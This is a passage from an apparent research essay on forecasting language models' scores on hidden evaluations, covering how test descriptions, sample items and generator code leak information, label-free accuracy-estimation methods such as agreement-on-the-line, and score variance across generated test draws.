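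Descriptions seem to be more useful for ranking tests than for predicting scores. Park and colleagues compared pairs of subsets from the same dataset, with the same model, metric and prompting. GPT-5 ranked them correctly much more often than chance, especially when the scores were far apart. Studies of individual tasks suggest the same pattern. *Messier* (2026) used the text of agent tasks to predict their difficulty, and did only slightly better than guessing the average difficulty of each benchmark. The text had a clearer advantage over the baseline after the researchers removed the differences between benchmarks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) used task features to rank tasks by difficulty reliably on familiar benchmarks, but describes transfer to unseen ones as an open problem.

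This is fairly good news for prediction evaluations, because the forecaster also has the initial evaluations. In the arithmetic example, the known scores show the model's general level, so the description only has to convey how the hidden problems differ. The forecasters in the EvalCast study had no comparable scores to start from.

### How a description gives away a public test

Park and colleagues first let GPT-5 use its own web search while forecasting, and found that this made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. Almost none of the descriptions named the dataset, but the other details were enough for a search engine to find the paper. They then switched to a tool that searched the preprint server arXiv and excluded each record's source papers. With this tool, GPT-5's error fell only from 14.7 to 14.0 points, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. In the live test, they allowed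 web search again but discarded any forecast for which GPT-5 had retrieved the target paper.

The details that make a description of a benchmark useful also make the benchmark easy to find by searching. Many benchmarks contain word puzzles, but very few take them from a weekly radio segment with separate sets for callers and listeners. Removing a public benchmark's name therefore does little to hide it from a forecaster with web access.

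A forecaster who identifies the benchmark can often download its items, in which case the organiser has unintentionally disclosed the whole test. Anyone who can run the model can then test it on those items without having to rebuild the test. If the model's score is already public, the forecaster can copy it. If the model is new, other models' scores are still a useful guide. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses 2,604 public scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, to study how well a new model's known scores predict its missing ones. The difficulty of the prediction depends partly on whether there are results for similar models and related benchmarks. A forecaster can use this method on a hidden test only after identifying the benchmark.

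Date filters are an unreliable way to limit searches to pages from before a certain date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives several reasons: sites update pages without changing the publication date, old pages carry new comments and sidebars, and search engines often don't know when a page first appeared.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured the effect with Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A model that received only pages free of later information scored 0.24, the same as with no pages. It scored 0.108 when given pages that strongly or directly revealed the outcome.

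Newer search services have the same problem. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested the date filters of several providers, and all of them let later information through. Exa could not date 61% of its results and let them all through. With filtered results from Exa, a Gemini model got a Brier score of 0.080, far better than any model or the betting market managed with evidence collected live. Most of the leaked pages were things like final scores and earnings releases, but filters that miss these will also miss leaderboards.

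An organiser who wants to use a public benchmark should assume that forecasters with web access will find it. The organiser could instead keep them offline, for instance in a monitored room like Chan's, or let them search only a fixed collection of pages saved in advance. Either way, forecasters can still use what they already remember. Writing new items is more work, but it leaves no published test to find.

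### What the EvalCast results leave open

Forecasting a benchmark score from a description differs from a prediction evaluation. Park and colleagues gave their forecasters no earlier results for the target model, so the study doesn't measure how well anyone can extrapolate from known results to a new distribution. It also doesn't test predictions of how further training would change a model's behaviour. The targets were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which people had written about at length, and nobody knows whether the same accuracy would hold for a small or unusual model.

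The study also doesn't compare short descriptions with long ones. Every record follows the same outline and includes as much detail as the papers supplied, so an organiser can't infer from the 14.8-point error how large the error would be with half the detail. The descriptions may also be better than most organisers could write in advance, since they come from finished papers whose researchers already knew which features mattered.

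GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may forecast better. The closest evidence is not encouraging, though it concerns a different task. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could predict a run's later scores from its results so far. Overall, neither did better than assuming the score would stay at its last value, and extra context about the run did not help.

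The EvalCast method gives organisers a practical baseline. Before a prediction evaluation, they can give a general-purpose language model the description of the test, without the initial results, and record its forecast. If the model under study is widely known, that forecast shows roughly how well someone could predict the results from public knowledge and the description alone. A developer who claims a special understanding of the model should be able to forecast more accurately.

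### Different readings and missing details

Two careful readers can understand the same description differently. In the bakery problem, one might subtract the burnt rolls and the sold rolls separately, while another might add them first and subtract once. This ambiguity usually matters little for a word like "step", because the initial evaluations include problems that the organiser has already labelled, so a forecaster can look at a three-step problem and see how the organiser counts.

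None of the known problems contains an "irrelevant number", so forecasters have no example to show them what the term means. A forecaster who pictures the age of a shop might expect a loss of 30 points on the affected problems and forecast 67.5%. One who pictures a second price might expect a loss of 60 points and forecast 52.5%, even if they agree about the model. The organiser can reduce this risk by defining any term that the initial evaluations don't illustrate, and by asking forecasters to write down how they interpreted it before they see the results.

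Omissions are harder to guard against, because organisers can only describe what they have noticed. Suppose the person who wrote the long arithmetic problems habitually put the question before the facts. If the model is bad at problems in that order, its score will fall for a reason missing from the description, and even a forecaster who understood the model perfectly would be wrong. Habits like this may be why Gill and colleagues' rebuilt reading tests were easier than the originals.

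A systematic search can find some omissions. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) tests plain-language hypotheses about what makes questions difficult. The researchers check whether each hypothesis helps predict the difficulty of unseen questions, then edit questions to change only the feature it names and see whether the difficulty changes as expected. An organiser could do the same with the hidden items, using models other than the target, and add any feature that passes both checks to the description. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* suggests that its method could in future be used to find tasks that turn out much harder or easier than their features imply, which may be contaminated or impossible to solve. In the arithmetic test, a search like this might turn up the problems that begin with the question. But someone, or some model, would still have to propose word order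 as a cause, whereas a forecaster who saw three or four of the actual problems could notice it straight away.

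## Showing a few examples

A few sample items can show forecasters patterns in the test set that the organiser never noticed and so left out of any description. How much more they reveal depends on whether the organiser chose them at random or by hand, and on whether they include correct answers or the model's own replies.

### Inputs, answers and replies

An input alone shows the format, length and tone of an item, and gives some idea of its difficulty. One bakery problem is enough to show what the organiser means by an "irrelevant number".

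The correct answer shows how the organiser will judge a reply. For the bakery problem it adds little, since forecasters can work out the 18 dollars themselves. It adds much more when the standard is a matter of judgement, such as whether a reply is politically biased. It can also reveal mistakes in the answer key, which would make even a perfect model score below 100%.

The model's replies are results from the hidden distribution, so a forecaster who sees them is no longer predicting from the initial evaluations alone. The replies may also show why the model fails. If its working for the bakery problem adds the shop's 15 years to the number of rolls, even a forecaster who can't run the model learns how irrelevant numbers cause its errors. An organiser who releases replies is in effect adding another initial evaluation, and should give the same replies to anyone whose forecast serves as a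 baseline.

### Five random examples

If a feature appears in a share s of the items, the chance that k random examples all lack it is

chance of missing the feature = (1 − s)^k

| Share of items with the feature | Missed by 5 examples | Missed by 20 examples | Missed by 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 25% | 24% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 5% |

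Half the arithmetic problems contain an irrelevant number, so five random examples will almost certainly include such a problem. The examples will probably miss a feature that appears in 5% of the problems. Missing it matters a great deal to a forecaster who has to predict the model's worst behaviour, but little for a forecast of average accuracy, because the score would fall by at most 5 percentage points even if the model failed every problem with that feature.

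A few examples are a poor guide to how common a feature is. Half the problems contain an irrelevant number, but more than a third of random sets of five will include at most one such problem or at least four. A forecaster who sees one such problem in five and assumes the share is 20% will predict 75% accuracy, which is 11 points too high, even though they know exactly how much an irrelevant number lowers accuracy.

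A forecaster with model access could simply run the model on the five examples. At a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error of the result (its typical distance from the truth) is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 5) ≈ 0.21

or 21 points. The model would get all five right about 11% of the time, so even a perfect result says little.

An expert who knows the model's chance of success on each kind of problem can learn much more from the same five problems by averaging the model's chances on them. That forecast has a standard error of about 8 points, because its only error comes from which kinds of problems happened to be drawn. Someone without that knowledge would need to run the model on about 33 random items to do as well.

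This advantage nearly disappears if the simulator uses the examples as templates for new problems. Running the model on 400 new problems with the same mix of lengths and irrelevant numbers gives a standard error of about 9 points, if the new problems are as hard as the originals. The evidence on rebuilt tests suggests that they often won't be. Still, five examples are far more useful for writing a larger test than as a test on their own.

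### How hand-picked examples mislead

An organiser who picks the examples by hand might choose five problems with irrelevant numbers, because these are the new feature of the test. A forecaster who knows the model perfectly but takes the examples as typical will predict 45.5%, 18.5 points too low. If shown five ordinary problems instead, the same forecaster will predict 82.5%, 18.5 points too high.

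The bias can be harder to spot when the organiser just wants the examples to be clear. They may well skip items with clumsy wording or a doubtful answer, so the examples look easier and cleaner than the test.

Hand-picking does let the organiser make sure that a rare feature appears. To do this without the bias, the organiser can divide the test into kinds of item and draw one at random from each. The arithmetic test has eight equally common kinds (four lengths, each with and without an irrelevant number), so eight examples drawn this way reproduce the mix exactly. If some kinds were rarer, the organiser would also have to state how common each one is. Forecasters should always know how the organiser chose the examples.

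### Whether the examples should count towards the grade

Five examples are just over 1% of a 400-item test, so a forecaster who runs the model on them gains almost nothing. In a 20-item test, they are a quarter of the items. If each item needs a yes or no answer, as in Chan's regulator example, a forecaster who knows five results and tosses a coin for the other 15 can expect 12.5 correct answers out of 20, or 62.5%.

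Dropping the examples from the graded set removes this advantage but can change the mix of problems. If ten of the 20 problems contain an irrelevant number, and the organiser shows five of those ten and then drops them, only a third of the remaining problems contain one. The expected score rises from 64% to about 70%, so a forecaster who relied on the stated share of one half will predict a score about 6 points too low.

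The organiser can avoid both problems by writing a few extra items in the same way as the rest, then choosing the examples at random from the whole pool before fixing the graded set. If the items come from templates, the graded set should not include any that differ from an example only in names and numbers, because a forecaster who knows the result for one can guess the others.

One of Chan's possible limits on disclosure is to describe only some of the hidden tests. An organiser who does this has a reason to keep the described tests in the grading and score them separately, because if the forecaster predicts them well and the others badly, the good forecasts probably depended on the descriptions.

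### Estimating accuracy without the answers

An organiser could go much further and release every hidden input while holding back the answers. This hardly protects the arithmetic test, since forecasters can solve the problems themselves. Even when answers are expensive to get, as with tissue images that need a pathologist, forecasters may be able to estimate the model's accuracy without them. Researchers have developed methods for this, mostly for image classifiers, because people who deploy a model often have plenty of new data but no budget to label it.

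One simple method uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) set a confidence threshold using items on which the model's accuracy is known. If the model is right on 93% of those items, they set the threshold so that 93% of them exceed it. The share of new items above the same threshold is the estimate of the model's accuracy on the new items. The average error was 0.8 points on a fresh collection of photographs for ImageNet, a large image benchmark, but 18.3 points on a test whose familiar categories contained types of object absent from the training data.

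Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, look at how the new inputs would change the network itself.

1. Run the model on the new inputs and record its answers as if they were correct.
2. Take a fresh copy of the network, with the weights it had before it learned the task, and train it on those inputs and answers.
3. Train another fresh copy on the same number of items from the original training data.
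4. Measure the distance between the two copies' weights. A larger distance predicts a higher error rate.

The method produces a distance, so a forecaster needs some datasets with known error rates to convert it into a predicted error rate. The distances explained 97% of the variation in error rates on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that the researchers tested with added blur, snow and other damage. They explained 60% on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The method also needs many inputs. The CIFAR-100 figure fell from 97% to 47% when the researchers used 100 photographs instead of 5,000.

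### Agreement between models

Later that year, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, described a method that compares several networks. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks' accuracies on new data often fall on a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on familiar data. Baek and colleagues found that the rates at which pairs of networks agree usually fall on almost the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require the answers, so a forecaster can use it to find the line without them.

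1. Collect at least three networks that do the same task, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar data.
2. Measure how often each pair gives the same answer on the familiar data, and how often on the new inputs.
3. Plot one rate of agreement against the other for every pair, and fit a straight line. If the points lie far from the line, don't trust the estimate.
4. Use the line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate for the new data.

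Before fitting the line, the researchers apply the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the points lie straighter. With a slope a and an intercept b from the agreement rates, the estimate comes from

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

CIFAR-10.1 is a new collection of photographs in the style of an older set. For this collection, a was 0.857 and b was −0.205. These values predict that a network with 90% accuracy on the old photographs will get about 81.4% on the new ones. The line through the networks' real accuracies predicts 80.6% for the same network.

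The table shows how well the agreement rates fitted a line (1 is a perfect fit) and the average errors in percentage points. The agreement column is for a refined version of the method that also uses each network's own agreement rates.

| New data | Fit of the line | Error, agreement | Error, confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new collection) | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
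| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

A forecaster would have had reason to expect the larger errors on the last two datasets, because the fits there were poor. On CIFAR-10.2 the fit was excellent, but the estimates were still off by almost 4 points. The slope there was 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy, and a forecaster can't see that difference without the answers.

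### Why some assumption is always necessary

Garg and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Even a forecaster who knows everything about the familiar data and has all the new inputs can't work out a model's accuracy on them without assumptions that determine the correct answers.

Suppose a model diagnoses flu in every patient who coughs and in no one else. In one clinic, half the patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu cough, as do 30% of those without it. The model is 80% accurate there. In a second clinic, 80% of patients cough. If flu is more common there but people with and without it cough as often as before, the model's accuracy is about 87%. If instead patients who cough and patients who don't each have the same chance of flu as in the first clinic, its accuracy is 77.5%. The inputs are the same in both cases, so the forecaster can't work out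 which figure is right by studying the coughs alone.

Researchers have therefore had to make assumptions about the shift, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most work on these estimates has relied on strong ones about where the change comes from. These assumptions can fail for language models too. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, on two altered versions of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, an estimate that corrected only for observed differences between the old and new problems was too optimistic. The error was smaller where the alterations affected only surface details, such as the numbers, than where they changed the logic of the problem.

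The proof doesn't help an organiser whose forecasters can work out the answers. In the arithmetic test, the correct answer follows from the question, so a forecaster who has the inputs can mark the model's replies without needing an estimate.

### Newer methods for language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the agreement method to language models lightly trained for particular tasks. Copies of the same model tended to agree too often on new data unless each started with a different random final layer. With a varied enough collection of models, the estimates were off by an average of 0.6% of the true score on one inference test and 3.6% on reading questions about Reddit posts. The method was unreliable for models without this extra training, which seriously limits its use in prediction evaluations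 of general-purpose models.

Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. If every model adds the bakery's age to the number of rolls, they may all get the same wrong answer. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise under a shift even when the answers are consistently wrong.

In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) checked whether a model gives the same answer when asked a question directly and in two steps. For "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", the steps would be to name the President at the time and then that President's wife. They tested 12 models on four sets of questions and estimated each model's accuracy from its consistency, using a line fitted to the other 11 models. The average error was 3.0 points, compared with 4.6 when they instead used the agreement among ten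 sampled answers to each question.

To fit that line, forecasters need the other models' accuracy on the same questions, so the method is much harder to use if the organiser keeps those scores private.

A model's confidence is a less dependable guide. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabelled items correlated strongly with its performance, but the correlation was much weaker for the other models in the study. Long replies are especially difficult. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested two models with a range of methods that need no answers, and every method performed close to chance on long replies.

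Past mistakes are another source of information. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used a second model to predict which items a classifier would get wrong, and counted the predicted errors. They tried this on tweets from 15 American cities and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. The method ranked the cities or categories more reliably when the classifier's accuracy varied more between them, so it is least useful for forecasting small changes.

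### Why these estimates count as simulation

The confidence, Projection Norm, agreement and consistency methods all start by running the model on the hidden inputs, so they are forms of simulation, although the forecaster never sees the correct answers. A forecaster can use them without knowing why the model fails and without rebuilding the test, a step where many simulations go wrong. Rammouz and colleagues' approach is a partial exception, because an error predictor can in principle work from the input alone, but it still has to learn from the model's earlier results.

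Also disclosing a few correct answers makes the estimates easier to check and correct. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) presents a method that learns from both labeled and unlabeled examples, so a forecaster given 400 inputs and the answers to 20 of them could use all of this data.

As in Turner's proposal, the organiser can safely release every input only if forecasters can't run the model or a close substitute. If they can run the model, a handful of examples reveals much less than the full set. Projection Norm gave poor estimates even with 100 inputs, so a forecaster shown only five would have to write more to get a useful estimate.

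## Disclosing the program that generates the test

If an organiser gives forecasters the program that generated the test, they don't have to imitate it, because they can run it to produce as many genuine items as a simulation needs.

Many benchmarks now come from such programs. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues, 2024) rewrote part of MATH as code that produces new versions of its problems, and published three sets of them. Leading models' accuracy was 58% to 80% lower on these than on the original problems, though the gap would probably shrink with better prompts. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released a library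 of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, games and other puzzles.

### Templates, settings and seed

A template is the fixed text of a problem with blanks for the details. *LPDS* (2026) describes each GSM-Symbolic template as specifying the variables, their constraints and the solution steps, with names and numbers treated as parameters. The settings control the items' properties, such as their length and how many contain an irrelevant number. The seed is a number that starts the random draws, so the same program with the same settings and seed always produces the same items.

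A generator for the arithmetic test might look like this:

```
TEMPLATES   = problems with blanks, each with a formula for its answer
DISTRACTORS = sentences containing a true but useless number

STEPS    = [5, 6, 7, 8]
PER_STEP = 100
SHARE    = 0.5
NUMBERS  = 2 to 60
SEED     = 4117

start the random draws from SEED
for n in STEPS:
    for i in 1 to PER_STEP:
        template = random choice from TEMPLATES with n steps
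        repeat:
            values = random draws from NUMBERS
        until every intermediate result is a positive whole number
        problem = template filled in with values
        if i <= SHARE * PER_STEP:
            add a random sentence from DISTRACTORS to problem
        save problem and template.formula(values)
```

The bakery template has blanks for values such as the trays, rolls and bag size, and its formula is (trays × rolls − burnt − sold) / bag size × price. A program can also include the scoring rule. *RLVE* (2025), which presents generated tasks for training models, defines each task as a template, a problem generator and a verifier that checks the answers. Each task also has a difficulty level, and raising it in a sorting task makes the list longer.

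| What the forecaster has | What the forecaster can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, settings and seed | Print the whole test with its answers | Nothing |
| Templates and settings | Produce any number of items from the test distribution | Which items are in the test |
| Templates only | Produce items at any settings | The mix of lengths and irrelevant numbers |
| Settings only | Write new problems to an exact specification | The wording |
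| Seed only | Nothing useful | Everything else |

If the organiser shows one item from the test, a forecaster with the code and settings can recover a short seed by trying up to a million seeds until one reproduces the item, and then generate the rest of the test. The organiser can prevent this by choosing a very long random seed, or by making the sample items with a different seed.

### Running the real generator

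A forecaster who has the templates and settings can run the program with a new seed and test the model on 400 fresh problems. The result estimates the model's accuracy on the whole distribution with a standard error of

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 400) = 0.024

or 2.4 points. The hidden test is also a sample of 400 problems, so its score differs from the model's long-run accuracy by a similar amount. The two errors combine to give a typical miss of about 3.4 points, or 2.4 if the forecaster runs 10,000 problems.

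Even an expert who knew the model's long-run accuracy exactly would typically miss by 2.4 points. That is about one point better than a forecaster who understands nothing about the model, and the second forecaster can close that gap by using more computing. The fresh problems are exactly as hard as the hidden ones, so the bias that spoils many rebuilt tests doesn't arise.

### How far scores vary between draws

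Nobody can forecast which items the seed will produce, so the variation between draws limits how accurate a forecast can be. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured this variation by drawing 50 sets of 100 questions, each with one question per template, and running 25 models on them. The standard deviation of a model's score across the sets ranged from 1.6 to 4.4 points.

In the table, "expected" is the standard deviation that 100 independent answers would have if each were equally likely to be right. GSM-P2 is a harder version that adds two clauses to each problem.

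| Model | GSM-Symbolic average | Standard deviation | Expected | GSM-P2 average | Standard deviation | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 3.4 | 3.8 | 44.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 2.6 | 3.2 | 63.4% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 88.0% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 94.0% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A model that sometimes slips in its arithmetic will score differently on each test set even when only names and numbers change, as the ICLR blogpost *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that scores varied at all, but the blogpost points out that they varied slightly less than chance would predict. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets were about 15 points apart, or about 4.5 standard deviations, which is the usual gap between the best and worst of 50 draws.

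The variation is smaller than expected because every set uses the same templates. If some templates are easy for the model and others hard, then

variance of the score = (p(1 − p) − v) / N

where p is the average accuracy, v is the variance of the model's success rates across templates, and N is the number of questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, this implies that success rates differ between templates with a standard deviation of roughly 18 points.

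GSM-P2 doesn't fit the formula. Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation there, measured from 50 sets, is 6.3 points, but 100 independent answers would give at most 5.0, apart from sampling error. The excess would be explained by sets with fewer questions, or by answers within a set that tend to be right or wrong together. An organiser should therefore draw 20 or more sets and measure the variation instead of relying on the formula.

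Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, did this for conversations in which new facts can overturn an earlier conclusion. They ran eight models on 20 draws of 60 conversations, 30 for each of two kinds of reasoning. For five of the models, the standard deviation across draws was below 4% of the average score, which is 3 points for a model that scores 75%. They also report that over 94% of the variance in accuracy was common to the draws. That figure is less reassuring for forecasters, because when some models score far higher than others, it can be close to 100% even if each model's score moves by several points between draws.

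Rerunning the model on the same items does not measure this variation. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for one model that answered the same items under three random seeds. It warns that these figures leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of items.

A generator also lets the organiser reduce the noise easily. The standard deviation of Phi-3.5-mini's score is 3.4 points on one set of 100 questions, but only about 0.5 points when the score is averaged over all 50 sets. The organiser can grade forecasts against an average like this so that good forecasters don't lose points because of an unlucky draw. If the organiser uses only one draw, they have to fix the seed before anyone sees a score, since picking the worst of 50 sets could move the result by 7 points.

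### The case for disclosing the code

Forecasters can use the code to answer questions that a description leaves open. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they chose ranges of numbers close to those in the original questions, but added in an appendix that they had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough valid problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) compared the generated questions with the originals and found systematically larger numbers in the generated ones. They also retested 20 of the models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change from the original questions, and the larger numbers accounted for the change in four of those eight.

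The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example shows how this can happen. The original question involves 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts used a separate test of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges that include the original values. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was 0.8 points. A forecaster told to expect "similar numbers" would have no reason to predict a fall for either model. A forecaster with the code would see the range and could consider how well each model adds three-digit numbers.

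Code also shows rare features that a handful of examples would probably miss. If a feature appears in 5% of the items, the program has a line for it with the probability 0.05. The list of distractors shows exactly what the organiser means by an "irrelevant number".

The generator's code doesn't help a simulator who can't run the model, so an organiser with a monitored room can disclose it freely. Forecasters in the room could run the generator without the model, count how often each kind of problem appears, and combine the counts with what they know about the model. Chan mentions scaling laws and explanations as methods developers might use to make predictions, and both depend on an accurate account of the test.

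### Withholding part of the program

An organiser who can't restrict model access might release the code without its settings, which can hide a lot about the test. Stojanovski and colleagues ran models on an easy and a hard version of each task, using the same generators with different settings. In one task, the model reads out a grid of numbers in a spiral. The grid is 2 to 10 numbers wide in the easy version and 25 to 50 in the hard one. From the easy versions to the hard ones, o3-mini's accuracy dropped by 33.8% on graph problems and by 71.9% in the code category, which has only two tasks. Settings can also change the kind of problem. The easy version of an integration task mixes several types of integral, while the hard version uses only one.

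If the organiser discloses the program without its settings, neither forecasters who run simulations nor experts will know which settings to forecast for, so this form of disclosure works best with forecasts conditional on the settings. The organiser should also delete the default settings, because a forecaster who finds a default range of 2 to 10 in the code will probably assume that the test uses it.

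Giving each setting as a range is a compromise. If the organiser says the average length is between six and seven steps and 40% to 60% of the problems contain an irrelevant number, the expert's rule predicts a score between 59% and 69%. But if the true values are the midpoints of the ranges, as they are here, a simulator who uses the midpoints will reproduce the hidden test exactly. The organiser can avoid this by placing each range at random around the true value.

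Forbidding forecasters to run the code they read gives much less protection than it seems to, because the arithmetic generator is about 20 lines long and anyone with a computer outside the room could retype it. The restriction also hurts honest experts, because a program's output can be hard to predict from its text. The bag size in the bakery problem can be any number from 2 to 60, but the program rejects draws in which the rolls don't divide evenly. A bag size of 3 passes about one time in three and a size of 50 about one time in fifty, so around half the bakeries in the test pack nine or fewer rolls per bag. An expert who expected many divisions by 47 would forecast too low. The organiser can fix this by printing a summary of the output alongside the code.

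Withholding the templates has more effect when there are few of them. Suppose the model's success rate has a standard deviation of 18 points across arithmetic templates, as estimated for Phi-3.5-mini, and the hidden test uses only eight templates. The model's long-run score on the test will typically lie about 6 points from its average over all the templates someone might have written (18/√8 ≈ 6.4), and a simulator can't reduce that error by running more problems. The expert faces the same uncertainty unless something else reveals the templates. Hiding only the lists of names makes much less difference, since Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing names affected scores less than changing numbers.

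### When the code doesn't contain the whole test

When the generator is a prompted language model, the prompt is only part of the program, because different models write different tests from the same instructions, as Anthropic's researchers found with political questions. The provider may also update or retire the model, and the same prompt and settings will then no longer reproduce the items.

*GSM-NoOp*, another version of Mirzadeh and colleagues' benchmark, adds one irrelevant statement to each problem. In the original study, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The questions were not released, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, guided by the three published examples. Claude produced 945 usable questions, and accuracy dropped by almost exactly as much as in the original study. The paper then had GPT-5.5 remove every question whose added statement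 a reasonable person might take into account, which left only 117. On those, the drop was at most 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

So a few examples and a capable model were enough to rebuild an unpublished test closely, at least when the underlying problems were public. The filter can also matter more than the prompt. A forecaster given only the prompt for the filtered test would have expected a fall of about 30 points for GPT-4o. Naming the filter isn't enough either, because one model applying it kept 12% of the questions and another kept 36%. An organiser who generates a test with a language model should disclose the model's exact version, the prompt, the sampling settings and every later check, and should save the items so that grading doesn't depend on running the model again.

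The program leaves out even more when a test has human participants. Suppose a test measures how often the model persuades people to change their minds about a local tax. The program chooses the arguments and assigns participants at random, but it doesn't contain the participants' replies, which shape each conversation. To simulate the test, forecasters would have to recruit similar people or use models in their place, and using models can distort the result badly. The organiser can therefore disclose the code even to forecasters who can run the model, because the code and the model alone won't give them the result. Experts will also need to know who the participants are, how the organiser recruited them and what they were told, because a test on students may give a different result from one on retired accountants.

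Long tasks in software environments raise a similar problem. A program might start a copy of a company's network and ask the model to find a fault. The code could be a page long, with nearly all the difficulty in the network, which responds differently to each thing the model tries. A forecaster who sees only the code learns little more than they would from a description of the task. A forecaster who also gets the network can simulate the test, but each attempt may take hours. Slow attempts also limit how many the organiser can run, so the organiser's own result will be noisy. If the test has 20 such tasks and the model solves about half, the score has a standard error of up to 11 points, so even a forecaster who knew the model's true success rate could miss the score by 9 points on average.

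## Experiments that varied what forecasters were told

Some outcomes are much harder to forecast than others, so we can't tell how much disclosure helps by comparing errors from unrelated studies. A fairer test is to have forecasters predict the same outcomes with different amounts of information. A few researchers have done this, mostly with language models as forecasters, but none of them asked for forecasts of a model's results on a new kind of test.

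### Predicting the effect of a code change

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used eight tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions. For each task, they started with a working program and its score. Language models proposed changes to the program, such as averaging its predictions with those of a second model, then wrote the code and ran it. The researchers analysed 269 of the resulting 288 ideas, after excluding failed runs and unusable predictions. Five models then forecast each idea's score without running anything.

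The researchers compared three levels of information:

1. The idea in words.
2. The idea and the code change that implemented it. This was the main setting.
3. The idea, the code change, a description of the data, and its first 20 rows.

Even at the first level, the forecaster also had the competition's description, the complete existing program and its current score. The study therefore measures the effect of adding detail to an already full description. None of its levels is equivalent to telling the forecaster only the axis of shift.

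To combine the tasks, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. They then plotted predicted changes against actual ones, fitted a straight line, and calculated

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances of the predictions from the line) / (sum of squared distances of the predictions from their mean)

A value of 1 means the predictions lie exactly on a line, and 0 means the line explains none of their variation. This measure is more lenient than the R² in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, which compares forecasts directly with outcomes. A forecaster who always predicted half the true change would score 1 on this measure, but 0.75 on that R² if the true changes averaged zero.

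Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest R² in the main setting, at 0.49, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (0.41), GPT-6 Astra (0.38), GLM-5.3 (0.18) and Kimi K3 (0.13). Removing the code change made the three strongest forecasters worse, while adding the data description and rows helped only Opus 5.5. The extra information made little difference to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Most of the differences were within the error bars, and only Opus 5.5's gain from the first level to the third was clearly larger than the noise.

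The code may have added so little because the ideas already determined most of the result. The researchers asked for proposals specific enough for another engineer to implement. In a separate trial, they had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and for 58 the two results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The exceptions included ideas that left a choice open, such as which extra data to use. In other cases, one of the models set its own time limit, stopped training early and fell back on a trivial prediction, which a forecaster would need the code to foresee.

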